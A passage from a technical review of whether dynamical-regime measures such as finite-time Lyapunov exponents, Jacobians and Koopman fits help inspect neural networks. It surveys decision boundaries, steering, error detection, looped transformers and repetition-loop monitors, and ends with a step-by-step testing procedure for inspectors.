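Training the transcoders on activity that included earlier errors reduced the rise in loss to 0.32 when they ran together, but the rise was 1.6 to 2.2 when they received the original activity. They had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes instead of copying each block faithfully. A low loss when all the transcoders run together is therefore weak evidence that each one is correct. These results and the earlier estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour show that current descriptions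 are incomplete even in networks whose layers often damp disturbances.

### Predicting, explaining and bounding

Whether chaos matters depends on what an inspector wants to know. It most hinders predictions of an exact output many steps ahead, because those require an error-free description. Running the network gives the exact output for any particular input, but an inspector may want a prediction that takes less computation or need to consider inputs that are not yet available.

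An explanation of a mechanism can be correct even if it cannot predict the network's state far ahead. An inspector can check it one step at a time, starting each step from the network's true state so that errors do not build up. For a system that runs on its own, such as a simulated climate, the inspector can also compare long-run statistics, as Mikhaeil and colleagues did with the shapes of attractors. These tests could support the three Lorenz equations as a description of a system even after two simulations of it had drifted apart. They would not help much with superposition or with finding a circuit among millions of components.

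Bounding behaviour means proving that a system will stay within certain limits, and a chaotic system can have such limits. For the Lorenz equations, consider the quantity

V = 28x² + 10y² + 10(z − 56)²

Working out its rate of change from the three equations gives

dV/dt = −20[28x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 28)² − (8/3)·28²]

V therefore falls whenever 28x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 28)² is greater than about 2,091. This is true everywhere outside a bounded region, so a trajectory that is far away must come back, although nobody can predict its exact long-run position.

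Proving that a small input change has only a small effect on the output is harder in a network that amplifies such changes. If a network stretches its most sensitive direction a thousandfold and the output must not move by more than 0.1, the linear estimate allows an input change of only 0.0001 in that direction. A crude bound that multiplies each layer's largest stretching factor can greatly overestimate the amplification, as measurements of Pythia-70M showed.

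The proofs by Hadad and colleagues that circuits match image classifiers set a narrower kind of limit. Their software gives the same inputs to a network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at chosen values, then compares their outputs. In a second test, the input stays fixed and the values outside the circuit vary over everything the network could produce from a region of inputs. A circuit can pass either test even if the network is chaotic over longer runs, as long as the two outputs stay close over the region and number of steps the proof covers.

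## Can measures of regime guide inspection?

Nobody can examine every input, layer and generated token of a large model, so a measure that indicated where to look would save inspectors a lot of work. Researchers have proposed using measures of regime to find the inputs that determine a decision, choose which layers to examine, spot wrong answers and monitor a model as it runs. Such a measure is worth computing only if it reveals something that signals requiring less computation do not. Two of these signals are the model's confidence in its own output and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activity of one layer.

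### Inputs near a decision boundary

A classifier divides its inputs into regions, one for each class, and near the boundary between two regions a small change to the input can change the answer. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) looked for these boundaries by calculating the largest finite-time exponent, from the input to the last hidden layer, at many inputs. They first trained small tanh networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. In deep, narrow networks, the inputs with the highest exponents formed a ridge along the circle. The ridge faded in networks with wider layers, apparently because a wide network spreads the inputs over enough dimensions for the output layer to separate the classes by itself.

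Storm and colleagues then studied a digit classifier with 16 hidden layers of 20 units and an accuracy of 98.88%. Test images with higher exponents were more often misclassified, and an ensemble of ten networks was less certain about them. When they altered a 9 in small steps until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose near the decision boundary and then fell. The exponent therefore tracks the boundary in narrow networks. They did not test whether it identified errors that the network's output probabilities would have missed.

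In the simplest case it cannot, according to a calculation in Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*. They consider an ideal classifier for two equally common classes, whose inputs follow normal distributions of equal spread around two centres. Let r be an input's distance from the boundary (negative on one side), p the probability that the classifier gives to one class, and α a number that grows with the separation of the classes. A small change in the input then changes p by at most this factor times its size:

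(α/4) · sech²(αr/2) = α · p(1 − p)

The exponent rises with this factor, so it is highest on the boundary, where p is 0.5. It depends on the input only through p, so sorting inputs from highest to lowest exponent gives the same order as sorting them from least to most confident, which requires no derivatives.

With three classes, the exponent can be worse than confidence at finding decision boundaries. Panahi and colleagues proved that for three equally spaced classes, the exponent peaks on the boundary between two of them only where each of the two has a probability above about 0.379. Below that, the exponent is lower on the boundary than on either side. A search for high exponents would find a boundary point with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, but could miss one with 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, where the classifier is even less certain. The gap between the two highest probabilities is a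 simpler measure, and it finds both points because it is zero at each.

The ridge also depends on where in the network the measurement stops. A two-class classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, has a logit equal to αr before the final conversion to a probability. The logit's slope is α everywhere, so it has no ridge. Training the logit towards +1 and −1 with squared error, as Storm and colleagues did for the circle, keeps the ridge.

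In hidden layers, a ridge can appear away from the decision boundary. Panahi and colleagues give the example of a network with two hidden units, tanh(x) and tanh(2(x − 1)), whose output uses only the first. The decision changes at x = 0, where the hidden layer stretches small changes in x by a factor of 1.01. At x = 1 it stretches them by a factor of 2.04, but mostly in the unit that the output does not use. They also devised a fine-tuning method that removes such misleading stretching. On a toy problem, it reduced the share of test points with more hidden stretching than the nearest boundary point from 19.2% to 0.12%. Because the method changes the network, it cannot help with inspecting an existing one.

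Sensitivity is more useful in combination with confidence. A first-order estimate of how far an input lies from the boundary is

distance ≈ |logit| / (size of the logit's gradient with respect to the input)

Two inputs can both have a logit of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, but lie at different distances from the decision boundary. If their gradients have sizes 0.5 and 10, the estimated distances are 4 and 0.2, so a much smaller change could flip the second input's label. An inspector can test each estimate by moving the input that far and checking whether the label changes.

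Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, used ridges of the finite-time Lyapunov exponent to change how a neural ODE trains. A neural ODE is a network whose state follows a differential equation instead of passing through separate layers. In two small examples where networks separated interlocking crescents of points, the ridge ran close to the decision boundary but did not match it exactly, because the exponent left out the final linear layer.

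Kuehn and Wöhrer then penalised exponents above 0.05 during training. A penalty over the whole running time lowered the exponents almost everywhere in the first example but hardly changed the decisions, because the final layer adjusted to compensate. Two networks can thus make nearly the same decisions with very different exponent maps. Penalising only the early part of the run widened the band of uncertain predictions between the classes, which they expect to make adversarial changes to an input easier to detect. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from two-dimensional problems. Even if the method works on images, attacks would be detected from low confidence, and the exponent would be used only in training.

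### Layers and directions

Stretching measured separately at each layer is a poor guide to where a model's important computation happens, because, as Farid found, the layers of trained Pythia models stretch different directions and partly offset one another. The stretching from a given layer all the way to the output is more relevant.

Some tools already use that quantity. The Jacobian lens averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the final one over many texts, applies this average to the middle layer's activity and converts the result into token scores, which give a list of words that the activity tends to lead to. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) relates the lens to finite-time Lyapunov exponents. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the same average to emphasise the directions to which later layers are sensitive before training a sparse autoencoder, so that the autoencoder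 uses its limited capacity on them. However, both tools would underrate a direction that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, because its average effect is zero.

The number of strongly amplified directions also limits what we can conclude from an intervention. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the Jacobian from a layer to the output scores and counted the stretching factors above a set fraction of the largest. The count was 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model, although both models' layers have thousands of dimensions. In the linear approximation, adding a vector from the remaining directions to a steering vector hardly changes its effect. Many different steering vectors therefore have nearly the same effect, and a vector that works need not be the direction the model uses.

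Choosing a layer to steer may not require a Jacobian. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) collects 500 differences in activity for each concept and layer, using five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, and measures their alignment, meaning how consistently they point the same way. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with high alignment. The best region of layers also varied greatly between concepts, which counts against relying on a single stretching profile for the whole model. A fair test would rank layers by stretching and by alignment, steer at the top few layers of each ranking, and compare the results. Using stretching to choose layers remains only a proposal until such a test favours it.

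Any such test needs a demanding standard for success. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models at every layer and measured how far the margin between two decisions moved. A layer passed only if the margin moved by at least 1.0 and at least three times as far as it did with a random direction of the same size. Eighteen Gemma layers passed and no Llama layer did. With the ratio alone, seven of Llama's 31 layers would have passed, even though the margin moved by at most 0.13 in those layers. A ratio can be large simply because the random direction had almost no effect.

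### Wrong answers

Another proposal is to detect errors from the path that hidden states take through the layers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions. A frozen model reads the question with each candidate answer, and a trained detector picks the answer whose path looks most like a correct answer's path.

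The detector has three parts. The first uses only motion, the change in the residual stream from each layer to the next. The second records which of 128 learned regions of state space the answer's last token falls in. The third uses the direction of the state, but not its length, at six middle and later layers. The "region" in the title is therefore an area of state space, and the method does not find the faulty step in an argument.

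The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method picked the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B. The trained methods' scores are averages over three versions, each trained on a different reasoning benchmark, and the first row includes the benchmark used for training. The last column shows the results of picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, without a detector.

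| Test | Linear probe | Motion only | All three parts | Model's own likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reasoning benchmarks | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 | 55.1 |
| Factual completion, wiki | 30.0 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.9 |
| Factual completion, news | 31.2 | 44.9 | 58.2 | 72.3 |
| Factual completion, expert | 55.5 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| Checking claims against evidence | 62.3 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 65.1 |

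The full detector beat both trained alternatives in every row and in two larger models. But the model's own likelihood did better than the detector on all three factual-completion tests, so the detector's advantage is mainly on reasoning questions. Most of its gain over the motion reader came from restoring information about where the state is. Motion alone, the part closest to a measure of dynamics, was only slightly better than a linear probe on reasoning and was worse on two of the factual tests. So far the detector has only chosen among supplied answers, so it is unknown how well it would judge a single answer.

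The paper also shows that an easy test can make a detector look better than it is. Always choosing the shortest answer, which requires no model, would have scored 88.8% on one question set and 95.9% on another. The paper excluded both sets, and on the remaining factual tests the shortest-answer rule does worse than chance.

Koopman methods describe the state's path with a linear rule. A nonlinear update can become linear if we track a suitable function of the state instead of the state itself. For example, x → x² is nonlinear, but ln x doubles at each step. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, used the simplest version, which finds the single matrix that best predicts each layer's state from the previous layer's. They fitted a separate matrix to each of 57 school and university subjects, using 100 questions per subject, and took the 50 strongest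 directions of each matrix as the subject's "fingerprint".

Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions in two and compared the fingerprints of the halves. For 97% of subjects, the fingerprint of one half was closest to that of the other half, compared with about 2% by chance. A subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as science or humanities, 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. Six other models of up to 8 billion parameters gave similar results. The fingerprints are clearly reproducible, but it is unclear whether they depend on the dynamics. Kayal and Dashti made no interventions, and they did not compare the fingerprints with the average hidden state for each subject, which might identify the subject just as well.

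The matrix also predicted the next layer's state only modestly better than a baseline that assumes the state does not change. On five subjects, its average relative error was 0.190, about 22% lower than the baseline's 0.245. The baseline does this well because the residual connection carries most of the state forward. A more elaborate version of the matrix that allowed for nonlinearity did much worse, with an error of at least 0.64.

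Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, borrowed their measures from studies of wakefulness and anaesthesia. They recorded 128 numbers from the hidden states of GPT-2-medium while it generated texts of 256 tokens, and computed an index with two components. The first is based on how long fluctuations in these numbers persist, and is highest when that persistence is near a value typical of the waking brain. The second measures how much the synchrony between the numbers varies over time. They rescaled each component across all the texts and averaged the two.

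| Condition (15 texts each) | Average index |
|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.411 |
| Reasoning prompts, random noise added to late weights | 0.191 |
| Reasoning prompts, 12 of 16 attention heads removed from each late layer | 0.167 |
| Reasoning prompts, temperature 2.5 | −0.194 |
| Prompts asking for repetition | −0.575 |

Among the comparisons with ordinary reasoning, only the one with high-temperature text remained significant after correction for multiple tests. An inspector could distinguish those two from the entropy of the output probabilities, or by reading the text. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that they did not control for output entropy. Layers 20 to 23 were damaged, but the recordings came from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, so damage could affect the index only by changing the generated tokens. The index is also relative to the 75 texts in the study, so a single new text cannot be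 scored on its own.

The published statistics are also inconsistent. For the comparison between reasoning and repetition, the means and standard errors imply a t-value of about 8, but the paper reports 2.48. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the index needs to be tested again before anyone uses it for inspection.

### Knowing when a loop has finished

Looped transformers offer a more direct use, since further passes through a loop that has reached a fixed point don't change its state. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) runs the loop until the hidden state converges, without a separate module to decide when to stop. *Looped Actor* (2026) adapts this design but stops when the output probabilities become stable, which still works if the hidden state keeps drifting in directions that don't affect the output.

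In one measured case, the possible saving is modest. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies a model trained with an average of eight loops. The median token converged by about the sixth loop, but about one in ten tokens needed all eight. By loop 16 the output had practically stopped changing, so the model had finished its computation rather than looping without effect.

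Tokens also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that later tokens in Huginn could settle before earlier ones, and that a token's position was a poor predictor of when it would settle. Each token reads the earlier ones through attention, so a settled token's state may start changing again if an earlier token's state changes. The paper counts a token as converged only if its state changes by less than 2% on every later loop observed. A monitor in a live run doesn't have data from those later loops, so it may stop looping on a token whose state would have changed again.

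Stopping rules can be compared fairly only if they are applied to the same states. A learned stopping module usually also affects training, so a model that has one may perform better only because it learned better states. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) avoids this in Ouro by keeping the loop fixed and changing only the stopping rule. Its baselines include stopping every input after the same number of loops.

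Convergence also doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 looped transformers to perfect accuracy on problems like those in training. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and with a single training recipe it ranged from 10% to 95% depending on the random seed. Measurements of the final loops could not be used to distinguish the models that were accurate on longer problems from those that weren't. Once a model reaches a fixed point, its Jacobian and any features extracted from its state are the same on every later loop, however it got there. An inspector therefore has to measure the loops before convergence, while the model is still computing its answer.

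### Warning of repetition

Repetition loops are an obvious target for a regime measure, because a model stuck in one is behaving in an ordered way. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied loops in reasoning models using 700 problems that tend to cause them, such as long division and logical paradoxes. As the text repeated, the hidden states for the same word in successive cycles became almost identical. Simple classifiers distinguished looping states from normal ones with over 99% accuracy.

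But by then the repetition is also visible in the text. Duan and colleagues looked for earlier signs by sorting a model's sentences into 200 groups according to their hidden states. When the model fell into a loop of repeated statements, its sentences began to cycle among the same few groups before any sentence was repeated word for word. At first the model restated the same ideas in different words, often after a burst of sentences starting with "But" or "Wait".

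Their alarm is based on the cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. In its usual form, the monitor updates a total at each step:

new total = max(0, old total + reading − allowance)

The method raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a single reading of 3 adds 2.5 to the total, which falls back to zero if the next readings return to their normal value of zero. Repeated readings of 1 add 0.5 each time and trigger the alarm on the eleventh step. The method therefore responds to a lasting shift in the hidden states but not to an isolated jump of this size.

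De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested whether monitors warn of loops before the loops begin. They generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and marked the token at which each loop began. They set each monitor's threshold on separate data so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of healthy responses, then recorded when it first raised an alarm.

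AUROC, the usual measure of such monitors, is the probability that a failed response scores higher than a healthy one. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, but it could never give advance warning because it fired on the last token. Linear probes on the Apertus model had an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as the probe at the worst.

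Linear probes gave useful warnings in two of the three models. In Apertus and Llama, more than half of the first alarms came before the loop began, and the median alarm was 137 to 232 tokens early. In Mistral, most alarms came after the loop had started. Six untrained baselines, based on text length, repeated phrases and the model's uncertainty, warned hardly more often than random alarms. In these tests, internal activity contained information that the baselines missed, but an ordinary probe was enough to detect it. To be useful for inspection, a regime measure would have to outperform that probe under the same conditions.

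Even a good monitor's alarms will often be false when failures are rare. If 3% of responses end in a loop, and a monitor flags all of them plus 5% of the rest, only about 38% of its alarms are real. Any automatic action triggered by an alarm should therefore be mild, such as resampling the last few sentences.

### A procedure for an inspector

These results suggest using a regime measure to choose what to test, and giving it no weight as evidence until the tests are done.

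1. Decide which outcome matters and which kind of step it concerns, then score the cheap signals first. These include output confidence, response length and a linear probe. If the regime measure ranks the cases in the same order as one of them, it adds nothing.

2. Measure stretching from the point of interest to the output, on the inputs in question. Repeat the measurement on an untrained copy of the network, as Fernando and Guitchounts did, and compare any fitted model with the guess that the state does not change. A pattern that also appears in the untrained copy comes from the design.

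3. If the network loops, measure the early loops as well as the last ones, and let some runs continue past the point where they seem to settle. If the state or the answer moves again, the loop had only slowed down.

4. Choose the alarm threshold on separate data, at a false-alarm rate that is acceptable in use, and record when each alarm comes. Random alarms at the same rate show how many early warnings would occur by luck.

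5. Change the flagged input, layer or direction and predict the result beforehand. Make changes of the same size in several random directions and in directions taken from real activity, since random ones alone can have unusually weak effects. Require a minimum absolute effect too, because a large ratio to a tiny control means little.

6. Repeat the whole test on paraphrased prompts, new topics and, where possible, a model trained from a different random seed. Include a trivial rule such as "choose the shortest answer". If that rule scores as well as the measure, the test set is too easy to show anything about the network.
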